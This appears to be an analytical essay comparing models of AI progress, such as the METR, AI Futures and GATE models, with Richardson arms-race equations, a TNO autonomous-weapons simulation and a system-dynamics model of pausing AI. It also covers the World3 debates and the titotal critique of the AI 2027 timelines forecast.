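A single benevolent planner sets investment to maximize people's consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner foresees the whole future correctly, so the model leaves out the late responses that cause much of World3's overshoot. Users can weaken this foresight by making the planner uncertain about what AI will be able to do, or unaware of some of the benefits of research. Either change tends to lower investment. A race would more likely raise it, but the model has no setting for rivals.

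### What comes from outside

All four models trace a loop in detail and take other things as given.

| Model | Spending | Chip supply | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Contained in an assumed path for computing power | Contained in the same path | Omitted |
| AI Futures Model | Assumed paths for computing power and staff | Contained in the same path, with no automated hardware research | Assumed to improve in step with algorithms |
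| Davidson | Assumed to rise faster as AI approaches human ability | Hardware improves with research spending | Omitted |
| GATE | Chosen by the planner | Costlier when it expands fast, with a limit from heat | Omitted |

Some of these omissions have opposite effects on the forecast. Lifland thought that a shortage of data would delay the Automated Coder a little, but that automated hardware research and chip production would shorten the later stages. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) raises a different objection, that the AI Futures Model treats the step from superhuman AI research to superhuman ability in everything else as one more milestone of AI research. Skeptics expect that step to depend on bottlenecks outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields. The AI Futures Project itself calls its translation from research ability to general ability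 very rough, which strengthens the objection. Evidence that AI speeds up AI research would support the first two stages of the model but would not test that translation.

None of the four models includes rivals or governments, so the table omits them. METR and the AI Futures Project model the progress of one leading developer. Davidson's model and *GATE* cover the whole world but treat its research as a single effort. A modeler can therefore represent a race only by raising the inputs (computing power, staff or spending), on the assumption that competition increases them.

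Such a change can have large effects. If a company doubles its computing power because it fears a rival, its research output rises 1.6-fold in METR's model with ζ at 0.7, the same gain as going from no automation to automating 90 percent of its research. If an agreement instead freezes the company's computing power in January 2026, the growth rate of its software starts to fall five times as fast as it otherwise would have, with the middle values used above.

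That second result is useful but incomplete for an official considering a limit on chips. The equation gives the same answer whether the company stopped buying because of a treaty, a shortage or a lack of money, and it leaves out competitors who might buy the chips instead. The AI Futures Project added the training run partly to estimate the effects of policies that reduce computing power, but its published forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technology allows. The model doesn't include governments becoming alarmed and intervening as AI becomes more capable.

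Software can also pass between rivals. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, warn that if an American company soon trained a Superhuman AI Researcher, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the AI itself. A model with only one developer leaves out this kind of transfer. In a model with two, theft would improve the rival's software without taking anything from the company that wrote it, so spending more on research would help both sides.

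## Simulations of arms races and of regulation

Lewis Fry Richardson's arms-race equations, published in 1919, include a rival who reacts, unlike the models of AI research. Modelers still start from these equations, and two researchers in The Hague have extended them to autonomous weapons. Models of regulation can take a similar form, with regulators in place of the rival.

### Fear, burden and grievance

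Let x be one country's stock of arms and y its rival's. Richardson's equations are

x′ = ky − αx + g

y′ = lx − βy + h

Here x′ is the yearly increase in x. The term ky stands for fear. The more arms the rival has, the faster the country adds to its own, and k measures how strongly it reacts. The term αx stands for burden. A large stock is expensive and tires the public, which slows further arming. The grievance g makes a country arm even against an unarmed rival, and it is negative if the country is content. In the second equation, l, β and h play the same roles for the rival.

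Mutual fear forms a reinforcing loop, and each country's burden forms a balancing one. To compare them, suppose the first country adds one unit of arms and keeps it. The rival arms until its burden offsets the extra fear, which takes l/β units. The first country answers each of those with k/α units of its own, so one full round turns one unit into kl/αβ units. If this number is less than one, each round is smaller than the last and both stocks settle. If it is greater than one, each round is larger and the stocks grow without end. The condition for a stable balance is therefore

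αβ > kl

The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* derive the same condition by solving the equations. Any departure from the balance point is the sum of two parts, which grow at the rates ½(−α − β ± √((α − β)² + 4kl)). Both rates are negative only if αβ is greater than kl.

Although the grievances g and h don't appear in the condition, they affect how many arms the countries end up with, and fear multiplies their effect. Suppose α, β, g and h are all 1. Without fear, when k and l are 0, each country keeps one unit of arms. If k and l are 0.5, each keeps two, and if they are 0.9, each keeps ten. At 1.1 there is no stable balance, and arms eventually grow by about 10 percent a year. Settling half the grievances would halve the stocks at 0.9 but would not stop the race at 1.1.

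Even two content countries can enter an arms race if they react strongly to each other's arms and start with large enough stocks. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is only defensiveness. If both countries scrap all their arms but keep their grievances, they immediately start to rearm.

Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that three countries can race even if every pair of them would be stable alone. For example, two equal rivals settle when α is 1 and k is 0.6. If a third joins, each country reacts to two stocks instead of one, so its total reaction rises to 1.2, above α, and all three race.

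Richardson also tried a version in which a country reacts to the gap between the two stocks instead of the rival's whole stock. The stocks always settle in this version, because a country that has caught up has no reason to arm more. Richardson thought it inadequate because arms races do occur. But the model produces a race again if both sides want to be ahead. If each wants 10 percent more arms than the other, no pair of stocks satisfies both, and only the burden of arming can stop them.

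### Late reactions and thin evidence

Governments need time to notice a rival's arms, agree on a budget and build factories. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, let both fear and burden act after a delay. A balance that would hold with instant reactions then fails if the delay is too long. For two equal rivals, their formula for the longest safe delay reduces to

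π ÷ (2(α + k))

With α at 1 and k at 0.9 per year, the limit on the delay is 0.83 years, or ten months. With a longer delay, the rivals overtake each other in ever wider swings. In an earlier analysis, Hill had put the limit three times as high, so a planner who relied on it would have thought a two-year delay was safe.

Richardson tested the equations on the years before the First World War, when France and Russia faced Germany and Austria-Hungary. If the two alliances are alike, adding the equations gives a straight-line relationship between total spending and its yearly increase. The four countries' combined defense budgets rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The yearly increases of £5.6, £10.1, £23.8 and £50.3 million lie very close to such a line, with a slope, k − α, of 0.73 per year. The line reaches zero growth at £195 million, just below spending in 1909. Richardson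 took this as the amount of arms that goodwill between the alliances could offset.

The fit is impressive, but there are only four points, and two numbers, the slope and intercept, were chosen to fit them. The total also doesn't show which countries reacted to which. Germany's budget even fell slightly from 1909 to 1911, while those of France and Russia rose. The total could have followed the same line if each alliance's spending had depended only on its own past spending, for example because its arms makers lobbied for more. Smith calls this an identification problem, because different models predict the same observations, as happened with the data center.

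Later researchers had far more data, but Smith reports that they found little evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to fit better from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seemed to break down at about the time both went nuclear. Richardson claimed only that the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think." They do not account for rivals anticipating each other's moves.

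### Two nations building autonomous weapons

At the Dutch research institute TNO, Wilmes and van Waas (2024), in *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities*, simulated a leading nation and a rising one that both acquire drones and other military robots. They began with a version of Richardson's equations that Forrester had built in 1984, and divided their model into three subsystems:

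- In the build-up subsystem, each nation estimates its rival's stock, multiplies it by the margin of superiority it wants, and orders what it lacks. New systems spend time in development before they enter service.
- The technology subsystem determines how autonomous and sophisticated new systems are, which depends on AI, skilled scientists and parts such as chips.
- The planning subsystem pays for the systems and their crews. If the budget is too small to keep up with the rival, the nation raises its defense spending.

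In this model, economic growth and technical progress are exogenous, so a race can't speed up AI, and even enormous military spending can't slow the economy.

The leader starts with a larger economy, more systems and better technology, while the rising nation's economy usually grows faster. The leader also has what Wilmes and van Waas call different ethical standards, which the model represents as more operators per system and longer training, so the same money buys the leader fewer systems.

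Many of the parameters are guesses, so Wilmes and van Waas ran the model 5,000 times, simulating 30 years each time, with values drawn from wide ranges. *Modelling a race for autonomy* (Wilmes, 2023), the thesis behind the paper, lists the ranges. The leader's economy starts at $2 trillion to $20 trillion and grows by 1 to 7 percent a year. Autonomous systems take 0.1 to 90 percent of the military budget. Every value within a range is equally likely to be drawn, and Wilmes acknowledges that this makes it impossible to tell probable worlds from improbable ones. The share of runs with a race is therefore not the chance of a race in the real world.

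A run counts as a race if either nation's defense spending, as a share of its economy, rises by more than 50 percent within five years. The winner is the nation with the more effective fleet at the end, measured as the number of systems times their average effectiveness. The last column below combines the other three.

| Policy | Runs with a race | Races the leader wins | Other runs the leader wins | All runs the leader wins |
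|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 26% | 50% | 40% |
| Both accept a cap on autonomy | 29% | 12% | 49% | 38% |
| The leader hinders its rival | 10% | 87% | 85% | 85% |
| Both hinder each other | 0% | – | 97% | 97% |

Wilmes and van Waas write in their abstract that most runs lead to races unless the leader's economy is strong and the rising nation can't develop advanced systems. In their results, however, only about 40 percent of runs lead to races. Wilmes reports that in two-thirds of the races at least one nation spends more than 46 percent of its GDP on defense, a level the thesis classes as extreme. Every run with such spending is a race, so excluding these runs would leave races in only about one in six of the rest. Wilmes kept them because the model was meant to find the conditions for a race, not its cost. But readers would also use the frequencies in the table to compare policies.

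### What the cap and the hindering assume

The cap limits weapons to the fifth of ten levels of autonomy, at which a machine carries out its own suggestion only after a human approves. Wilmes and van Waas consider it bad for the leader, which wins 12 percent of races under the cap instead of 26 percent. Because nations can no longer compete on the quality of their weapons, they compete on numbers, which favors the rising nation because it needs fewer people per machine. But the cap also prevents many races, and the leader does better when there is no race, so its share of wins over all runs falls only from 40 to 38 percent. A government that mainly wanted to avoid a race could reasonably prefer the cap, as long as both sides obeyed it. Wilmes and van Waas doubt that they would, because inspectors can't check autonomy by counting, as they can with missiles.

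The 29 percent is an average over three versions of the cap. According to Wilmes, races occur in 24 percent of runs if the cap applies from the start, 30 percent if it begins after 15 years, and 32 percent if it begins when one nation reaches the fifth level. Policies that started earlier also worked better in World3.

Hindering the rising rival looks far more effective, partly because of how the model defines a race. When the rival has as many systems as the leader, the leader cuts off the rival's funding for more. When the rival's systems are as good, the leader cuts off its access to chips and scientists. The model defines a race as rapidly rising defense spending, so cutting off the rival's funds comes close to ruling out a race by definition. When Wilmes tested the two measures separately, cutting off funds reduced races to 14 percent of runs. Cutting off chips and scientists, which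 is closer to an export control, reduced them to 35 percent, and the leader still won only about 41 percent of all runs.

In the model, both measures always succeed and have no downside. But Wilmes and van Waas have in mind hindering a rival through disinformation campaigns, trade embargoes, and hiring away or even killing its scientists, so a real rival would probably retaliate in ways the model omits. They also note that Dutch chips reached Iranian drones despite sanctions. If hindering either works fully or changes nothing, it would have to work in 37 percent of cases to prevent as many races as a cap that everyone obeys, and in more if failed attempts made the rival angrier.

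The model also leaves out diplomacy, alliances and trade, so a nation that feels threatened can respond only by building more or, in some runs, by hindering its rival. It is therefore a poor guide to whether two governments should negotiate. It can still show why an agreement that limits only quality might shift competition to quantity, and a negotiator could look for that effect in a real treaty.

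In the TNO model, races are more common when both nations react quickly, so Wilmes and van Waas suggest that a third party could calm the nations and lengthen their reaction times. Faria and Martynyuk instead conclude that slow reactions make a race worse. The conclusions differ partly because the two studies measure different things. The TNO study tests whether spending jumps within five years, which is less likely when nations react slowly. Faria and Martynyuk test whether arms stocks ever settle, and in their equations a delay also postpones the restraint that comes from the burden of arms. The two models therefore support opposite advice to a government deciding whether to pause before it answers a rival's new AI system.

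### A model of pausing AI

Slowing AI down depends on regulators as well as rivals. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* (2026) describes a model of how regulation comes about, which WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues built at AI Safety Camp, a research program. The model has three layers. The bottom layer, Reality, contains the technology and the market. Developments there cause present harms and raise the risk of future ones, and these harms and risks make up the second layer, Perception. In the third layer, Response, public concern and activism push for regulation while industry pushes against it. Any resulting regulation limits development in the bottom layer.

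In the main reinforcing loop, better AI speeds up AI research and attracts investment. In a second, the more the economy depends on AI, the more money there is for lobbying against a pause, which allows AI to grow further. In the main balancing loop, harm from AI angers the public, and that anger leads to regulation. Safety research has a mixed role because more capable AI helps researchers study how to control AI but is also harder to control.

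All of these quantities run from 0 to 1. For capability, 1 means full artificial general intelligence (AGI), at which point many of the model's assumptions no longer hold. The shared scale makes it easy to combine different kinds of quantities, but nobody can measure public anger as 0.4, so the strength of each link is a judgment. The model also represents accidents and scandals as a smooth "incident rate." One disaster and a steady run of small failures can have the same average rate, although the disaster may be much more likely to produce a law.

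When a run looked implausible, the team reconsidered the assumptions behind it and corrected the model. This helps to find mistakes, but it also makes a plausible run weak evidence for the model. The team has not run sensitivity tests, for lack of time and suitable tools, and calls them the natural next step. Users can change the parameters, but trying a few settings by hand won't show which conclusions depend on a narrow choice of numbers. The team disputes the criticism that the parameter values give a false impression of precision. It regards the diagram of causes as the main product and the simulation as a check on the diagram's consistency.

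Its clearest practical finding is that the path from an incident to a law has many steps, each of which takes time and loses some of the pressure to regulate. If there were five steps and each passed on 80 percent of the pressure, only about a third would reach the end. The team therefore thinks a modest transparency law could matter a great deal if it helped governments respond faster to the next incident. Pressure can also grow along the way, for instance if the public takes an incident as a warning of worse to come.

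### Capacity and its limiter

The team also built a much smaller model of the contest between growth and regulation. It contains a capacity that feeds its own growth and a limiter that responds to the gap between the two. The following equations reproduce the behavior that the team reports:

G = C − L

C′ = aG

L′ = bG

C is capacity, L is the limiter and G is the gap. The number a measures how fast the gap turns into new capacity, and b how fast it turns into new limits. Subtracting the third equation from the second gives G′ = (a − b)G. If a is greater than b, the gap grows exponentially and so does capacity. If they are equal, the gap stays constant and capacity grows in a straight line. If b is greater, the gap closes and capacity levels off. The team concludes that the shape of the curve depends only on the ratio of b to a, while everything else affects its scale.

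With a at 0.5 per year, and C and G both starting at 1, capacity develops as follows:

| Strength of the limiter, b | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 9.6 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5.3 |

After two years, the capacities for the weakest and strongest limiters differ by about 10 percent, which could easily be less than the uncertainty in any measure of AI capability. By year 20, one capacity is six times the other. An official who waited to learn from the data whether regulation was keeping up would lose several of the years in which strengthening it would help most.

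Passing the threshold also doesn't guarantee safety. Capacity levels off at 1 + a/(b − a), which is 6 if b is 0.6 but 51 if b is 0.51. Whether either level is dangerous depends on facts about AI that aren't in the equations. The equations also assume that limits never wear off. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) treats the permanent removal of a dangerous capability as a limit of this kind, but says that defenders who rely on detecting attacks have to keep improving as attackers do.

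The rule about the ratio also assumes that regulators react at once. Suppose instead that they respond to the gap as it was some time earlier, and that b is 0.6. Capacity still levels off at 6 if the delay is six months, but if the delay is four years, capacity reaches about 4,000 by year 20 and keeps growing exponentially. Once the delay exceeds 1/a, which is two years here, no value of b makes capacity settle, because a stronger response only replaces steady growth with widening swings. These equations support the team's interest in transparency laws, because with a delay that long, faster reactions could make capacity settle but stricter limits could not.

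## What happens when the equations are changed

In the small model of growth and regulation, making the regulators act four years late turned a plateau into exponential growth. From 1972 on, critics of the world models similarly changed an equation or added a missing link, then ran the model again to see whether the world still collapsed. If a plausible addition removes the collapse, the collapse depends on what the modeler left out, and readers have to judge whether leaving it out was reasonable. AI forecasts have the same weakness, and small changes to their equations have moved their predicted dates by years.

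### Technology in Forrester's world

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, wrote the best-known attack, *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973). It criticized Forrester's World2, though people often cite it against World3 too. World2 had no technical progress, so the same capital and resources could never yield more than they did in 1970. It also had no prices, so a shortage of one input did not lead producers to replace it with another. Its population grew faster as living standards rose, whereas population growth in rich countries had slowed. Nordhaus also objected that Forrester had not estimated the relationships from data. When Nordhaus changed the equations for technology, substitution and births, the model produced growth instead of decline.

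Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) replied in *The Debate on World Dynamics* that Forrester's population curve gives the effect of material living standards alone, with food, crowding and pollution held fixed. Rich and poor countries differ in all of these at once, so, they argued, Nordhaus had compared two different things. Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025) side with Forrester in *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model*. They report that Forrester and his coauthors also argued that Nordhaus had treated curved relationships as straight lines and that the model was meant to explore policies, not to forecast a date.

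The point about population is sound, but it shows only that Nordhaus's data could not refute the curve, not that any data support it. Leaving out technology also matters when the model is used to study policies. Halting growth prevents a collapse if industry can't learn to use fewer resources, but may only keep people poorer if it can. A model that leaves out technology will favor halting growth, whatever the model's purpose.

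In *World Dynamics: A Note* (1972), Robert Boyd added a sixth stock, technology, to World2 and let it affect the other five in the way a technological optimist would expect. The collapse disappeared, and people in the model ended up with a high standard of living. Running the model could not settle whether Forrester or the optimist was right about technology, because each could get the future they expected by building in their own assumption. Boyd did not offer the new result as a better forecast.

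### Improvement that continues

In *Models of Doom* (1973), Cole, Freeman and colleagues at the University of Sussex changed World3 to let people keep discovering resources and keep getting better at controlling pollution. They found that steady improvement of 1 or 2 percent a year could postpone the collapse indefinitely.

The *Limits* team had mostly added each improvement in a single step. The difference matters because growth is exponential. Suppose output grows by 4 percent a year from 1970. World3 limits how much pollution can be absorbed, so pollution must pile up once emissions have risen 25-fold, if not earlier.

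| Pollution per unit of output | Growth of emissions per year | Emissions reach 25 times the 1970 level |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4 percent | 2050 |
| Falls to a quarter, once | 4 percent after the drop | 2085 |
| Falls 1 percent a year | 3 percent | 2077 |
| Falls 2 percent a year | 2 percent | 2131 |
| Falls 4 percent a year | None | Never |

A single large improvement delays the crisis by 35 years. An improvement of 2 percent a year delays it by 81 years, to after 2100, when World3's runs end, so someone who looked only at the run would think the problem solved. These dates are only illustrative, because growth in the actual model also slows for other reasons. But as long as output grows faster than technology improves, the Sussex result is a long postponement, and the team's claim that growth eventually overtakes technology still holds. If technology keeps pace with output, the claim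 fails. The two groups therefore disagreed about how fast technology would improve over the next century, which neither could observe.

### What technology costs

The World3 team replied that the Sussex group had modeled technological improvements as free and immediate. Real improvements take years to develop and install, and they use up capital.

A delay alone does not bring the collapse back. If pollution per unit of output begins to fall by 4 percent a year, but 20 years late, emissions still stop growing. They level off at 2.2 times their starting level instead of staying at it, which is worse and could be disastrous if a dangerous threshold lies between those two levels.

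Cost is the stronger objection. With three dollars of capital per dollar of yearly output and plentiful resources, World3's industrial capital stops growing when investment falls from 37 percent of industrial output to about 23 percent. Technology could therefore take up about 14 percent of industrial output before growth ended. *Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus 1992) cites an official estimate that pollution control cost the United States 1.9 percent of its national product in 1987. Even if industrial output were only a third of national product, that would be about 6 percent of industrial output, well under the 14 percent limit.

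Martin Weitzman, an economist who commented on Nordhaus's paper, thought such figures too low. When cleaning up is difficult, a society does better to protect the environment partly by producing less, and company accounts don't include the lost production. The full burden could be two or three times the spending, which would bring the American figure close to World3's limit or past it. The team's 2004 scenario, in which the cost of comprehensive technology leads to a decline, is therefore not absurd. But it depends on the modelers' estimates of what technologies that did not yet exist would cost.

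### Doubts of the makers

In their 1974 technical report, World3's makers themselves questioned the model's constant capital-output ratio, its rule that investment gets whatever output is left over, and the small role it gives labor. The growth equation for industrial capital shows how much the first two matter.

When 30 percent of the resources remain, capital shrinks by 1 percent a year. If producing a dollar of output took $2.25 of capital instead of $3, capital would grow by 1.1 percent a year. But once only 20 percent of the resources remain, capital shrinks by 2.2 percent a year even with this higher productivity. Raising productivity therefore postpones the decline, but its cause remains unless resource use falls.

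The rule for investment has a larger effect. When food and services run short, World3 cuts investment but leaves the share for consumer goods at 43 percent. In the earlier example of such a shortage, with 40 percent of the resources left, capital shrank by 2.6 percent a year. If consumption fell to 23 percent instead and investment stayed at 37 percent, capital would grow by 2.7 percent a year. The physical conditions are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the model's assumption that a society short of food will keep buying consumer goods and let its factories wear out.

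Labor affects industrial output in World3 only when there are too few workers to run the machines. Otherwise, more workers or better educated ones add nothing. Economists usually treat labor as the most important input, as Nordhaus did in the 1992 paper.

### Four ways to end growth

That paper appeared after the *Limits* team had published *Beyond the Limits*. Nordhaus found the new version of World3 almost identical to the old one and compared it with a much smaller model, which has a single equation for output:

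Y = A × L^0.6 × N^0.1 × T^0.1 × K^0.2

Y is yearly output, A is the level of technology, L is labor, N is the natural resources used that year, T is land and K is capital. Each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 percent. Producers can always replace a scarce input with more of the others, although each further unit replaced takes more of them.

Land is fixed, and capital grows in step with output. Write h for the yearly rate of technical progress, n for population growth and m for the rate at which resource use declines. The growth of output per person is then

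h/0.8 − 0.25n − 0.125m

The second term arises because more people share the same land, and the third because resources run down. Nordhaus set n at 1 percent and m at 0.5 percent, which gives the following results:

| Technical progress per year | Growth of output per person | Output per person after 100 years, if it starts at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.31 percent | 0.73 |
| 0.25 percent | None | 1 |
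| 1 percent | 0.94 percent | 2.6 |
| 2 percent | 2.19 percent | 8.9 |

Living standards therefore rise if technical progress exceeds a quarter of a percent a year. Developed countries had historically achieved 1 to 2 percent.

The first row shows that the form of the equation matters at least as much as the added technology, to which Nordhaus attributes the result. Without any technical progress, output per person falls by about a quarter in a century, whereas in the standard run of *Beyond the Limits*, industrial output per person falls to about 5 percent of its peak by 2100. Easy substitution turns the collapse into a slow decline, and technology then turns the decline into growth. Someone who accepts technical progress but doubts that capital can always replace resources has reason to be less reassured by the table.

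Nordhaus took that doubt seriously. An input is essential if production needs some minimum amount of it, however much people have of everything else. Without the right kind of technical progress, any of four conditions ends growth:

- Natural resources are essential and run down. Output eventually falls as fast as the supply of resources.
- Land is essential for food. Total output stops growing, and output per person falls as the population rises.
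- People have more children whenever incomes rise, which holds incomes at subsistence. If resources are also essential, the population then shrinks toward extinction.
- Every unit of output releases a fixed amount of a pollutant that becomes catastrophic above some level. Output can't go beyond the point at which nature removes the pollutant as fast as industry emits it.

World3 satisfies all four conditions, which explains why the team's more favorable runs also ended in collapse. Doubling the resources or farm yields leaves those conditions in place, so the team's tests could not show whether a differently built model would collapse too.

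Carbon dioxide illustrates the fourth condition. Nordhaus supposed that doubling its concentration, which would add about 600 billion tons of carbon to the air, would be catastrophic. At that concentration, natural processes would remove about 5 billion tons a year. Since two-thirds of emissions stay in the air at first, the world could safely emit 7.5 billion tons a year, a quarter more than in 1992. If emissions per dollar of output never fell, world output could grow by only about a quarter. Only cleaner factories, not more productive ones, would raise that limit. Nordhaus did not think anyone had shown these assumptions to be realistic.

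Nordhaus conceded that critics would have been wrong to call the pessimistic scenario impossible. Prices can signal that a resource is running out, but they can't create a substitute that doesn't exist. The question was therefore empirical. Nordhaus used separate studies of energy, minerals, land and pollution to estimate that resource and environmental limits would reduce annual growth in output per person by about 0.3 percentage points, to 1.3 percent instead of 1.6, until the middle of the 21st century.

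Robert Stavins, another commentator, found that overshoot and collapse do make sense for some living things. Some species need a minimum population to breed successfully, so hunters could wipe out the passenger pigeon without shooting every bird. Stavins considered minerals safer because their owners charge more as supplies become scarce, and buyers respond. Nobody owns the fish in the open sea, so nobody charges fishing fleets more as stocks fall. An adaptive loop is therefore more plausible where the people who cause a shortage also pay for it.

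Weitzman asked why two groups of intelligent people, ecologists and economists, saw the evidence so differently. Ecologists find a limit to growth in every species they study, while economists find a history of people overcoming limits. Weitzman leaned toward the economists but noted that a century earlier their own profession had expected growth to end, so economists could change their minds again.

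### Data centers in World3

An extension can also leave a model's behavior almost unchanged. Guliyeva and colleagues added AI data centers to the 2004 version of World3. They assumed that a share of industrial output goes to AI and multiplied it by the carbon emissions and electronic waste per unit of spending, both of which fall over time as equipment improves. They added the result to the model's existing stock of pollution. In the standard run, adding AI makes that stock peak later and 4 percent higher, and leaves it 45 percent larger in 2100. The difference in 2100 is larger partly because pollution in the original run has fallen far below its peak by then.

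The direction of the result was predictable because the only change was a new source of pollution. Data centers in this version don't compete with other industries for capital, use up metals, raise productivity or improve pollution control. Guliyeva and colleagues first tried to build a complete AI sector but gave up because it needed too much data. They call their version a proof of concept and warn that its inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten.

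The extension shows that AI can be added to World3, but not whether AI brings the simulated collapse closer. That depends on whether data centers increase depletion and pollution more than AI reduces them by making industry more efficient, which is the old disagreement about technology.

### A curve that reaches infinity

Similar questions arise about *Timelines Forecast*, the forecast behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that does all the coding work of the company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. Their simpler method extrapolated the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In March 2025 the best public AI had a time horizon of 15 minutes at a success rate of 80 percent, and they estimated that the time horizon was doubling every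 4.5 months.

They were unsure whether the doublings would keep the same pace. Lifland gave a 45 percent chance, and Jurkovic 40 percent, to a "superexponential" curve, one that grows faster than any exponential. In their version, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The time for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) ÷ 0.1

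As n increases, 0.9^n approaches zero and the total approaches 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028.

| Doublings | Time horizon | Months if all doublings take 4.5 months | Months if each takes 10 percent less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | About 1.5 months of work | 45 | 29.3 |
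| 20 | About 130 years of work | 90 | 39.5 |
| 40 | About 140 million years of work | 180 | 44.3 |

The forecast uses this curve only up to the horizon that a superhuman coder needs, which Jurkovic put at 1.5 months and Lifland at ten years. It also assumes that AI speeds up research along the way, so its dates are earlier than those in the table.

A blogger known as titotal pointed out in a June 2025 critique that the formula for the 45 months does not include the starting horizon. Suppose AI could manage only tasks that take people 15 nanoseconds, and everything else stayed the same. The AI would be 60 billion times further from its goal, but it would reach a horizon of 1.5 months only about 15 months later than in the original forecast.

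In their December 2025 reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters accept the derivation but reject the way titotal changed the starting point. They tie the speed of doubling to the AI's capability, not the date, so a less capable AI should start with slower doublings. If the starting horizon were 7.5 minutes instead of 15, the first doubling would take 5 months, and the curve would reach infinity after 50 months. If it were 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling would take 16 years, and the curve would take more than 160 years to reach infinity.

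This removes the absurdity about nanoseconds but does not explain why the doublings should shorten at all. The *Response* gives two reasons. The first is that the time horizon measures a task by how long people need for it, so an AI that codes better than people on tasks of every length has no finite horizon. If a finite amount of effective compute is enough to build such an AI, the curve must reach infinity at a finite point. The second reason is that long tasks depend mostly on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, whereas short tasks each need their own specialized knowledge. Someone who can manage a one-year project already has most of what a two-year project requires.

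Both arguments are reasonable, but neither establishes when the shortening begins or why it should be 10 percent every time. Lifland expects the effect to become substantial only at horizons of weeks to months, and thought the formula was too aggressive for shorter tasks. The date at which the horizon becomes infinite depends heavily on when the shortening begins. If doublings kept taking 4.5 months until the horizon reached 64 hours, about eight working days, and then began to shorten, the horizon would become infinite after 81 months instead of 45.

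### Two curves through the same points

Data could in principle decide between the curves, but their early parts look much the same. titotal fitted two curves to METR's measurements of the time horizon, each with three adjustable parameters. One had the superexponential form from the forecast. The other also accelerates but never becomes infinite. Both fit the measurements about equally well. By 2030, the first had reached infinity, while the second had reached only a few months.

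The *Response* agrees that people can draw many lines through these points and reach different conclusions. It defends the forecast on the grounds that somebody deciding whether to start law school has to assume something about AI, and an explicit model is better than intuition alone. Forrester had defended the world models in much the same way. This is a good argument for building models and for taking an early date seriously, but it gives no reason to prefer one curve over the other. A student should plan for both, and would learn more from seeing them side by side than from an average.

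By running the model backward, titotal also exposed an error in the equation for how much AI speeds up research before the superhuman coder arrives. A speed-up of 1.1 means that research goes 10 percent faster than without AI. Lifland had meant the part above 1 to grow by a constant percentage, from 0.1 at the start to 7.5 at the end. Halfway through, it would be 0.87, for a speed-up of 1.87. The code instead applied the constant percentage to the whole number, from 1.1 to 8.5, which gave a speed-up of 3.06 halfway through. Both versions start and end at the same values, but the error made the median forecast about nine months earlier.

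The forecasters corrected this and other problems that titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, had found, made a few small improvements of their own, and reran the simpler model with Lifland's parameters. The median date for the superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability that it would arrive by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent. That made arrival by then less likely than not, but still likely enough to prepare for.

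### Remodeling against new evidence

The forecasters then replaced the whole model with the AI Futures Model. Their announcement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), states that better modeling moved their median for full automation of coding by roughly three to five years. This was more than the new evidence of the preceding months had moved it. With all parameters at their middle values, the superexponential version of the old model gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder, and the new model gave December 2031. The announcement divides the five years as follows:

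| Change | Later by |
|---|---|
| AI adds less to research before coding is fully automated | About 2 years |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labor | About 1 year |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | About 1 year |
| New estimates of parameters, mostly for the time horizon | About 1 year |

Three of the five years, shown in the first two rows, came from changing or correcting equations. Only about 0.6 years came from seeing the 80 percent time horizon grow more slowly than the forecasters expected.

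Part of the first row was an omission that the forecasters had not noticed. The old model assumed that software progress never gets harder. In METR's equation, this means setting β to zero, which removes the balancing loop. If AI permanently doubled research output, software would improve twice as fast forever. With β at 0.65, the same doubling raises the growth rate only temporarily. Software ends up about 2.9 times as efficient as it would otherwise be, and the gap stops widening. Unlike this omission, World3's omission of technical progress was deliberate, and its critics knew that.

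The forecasts are still useful despite the five-year change. The later model is better because it includes diminishing returns, and Lifland's original range for the superhuman coder, 2025 to 2039, was wide enough to contain the new date. Lifland also distrusted the equations from the start, and chose a median of 2030 instead of the preferred model's 2028 to allow for unknown mistakes. The announcement says that 2030 now looks more accurate, so Lifland's judgment about what the model might be missing improved on its answer.

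The choice of curve still matters in the new model. With the parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, the model predicts the Automated Coder in 2034 under ordinary exponential growth, five years later than under superexponential growth. If the faster doublings of recent years continue, the exponential forecast is 2030. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, so revisions have gone in both directions.

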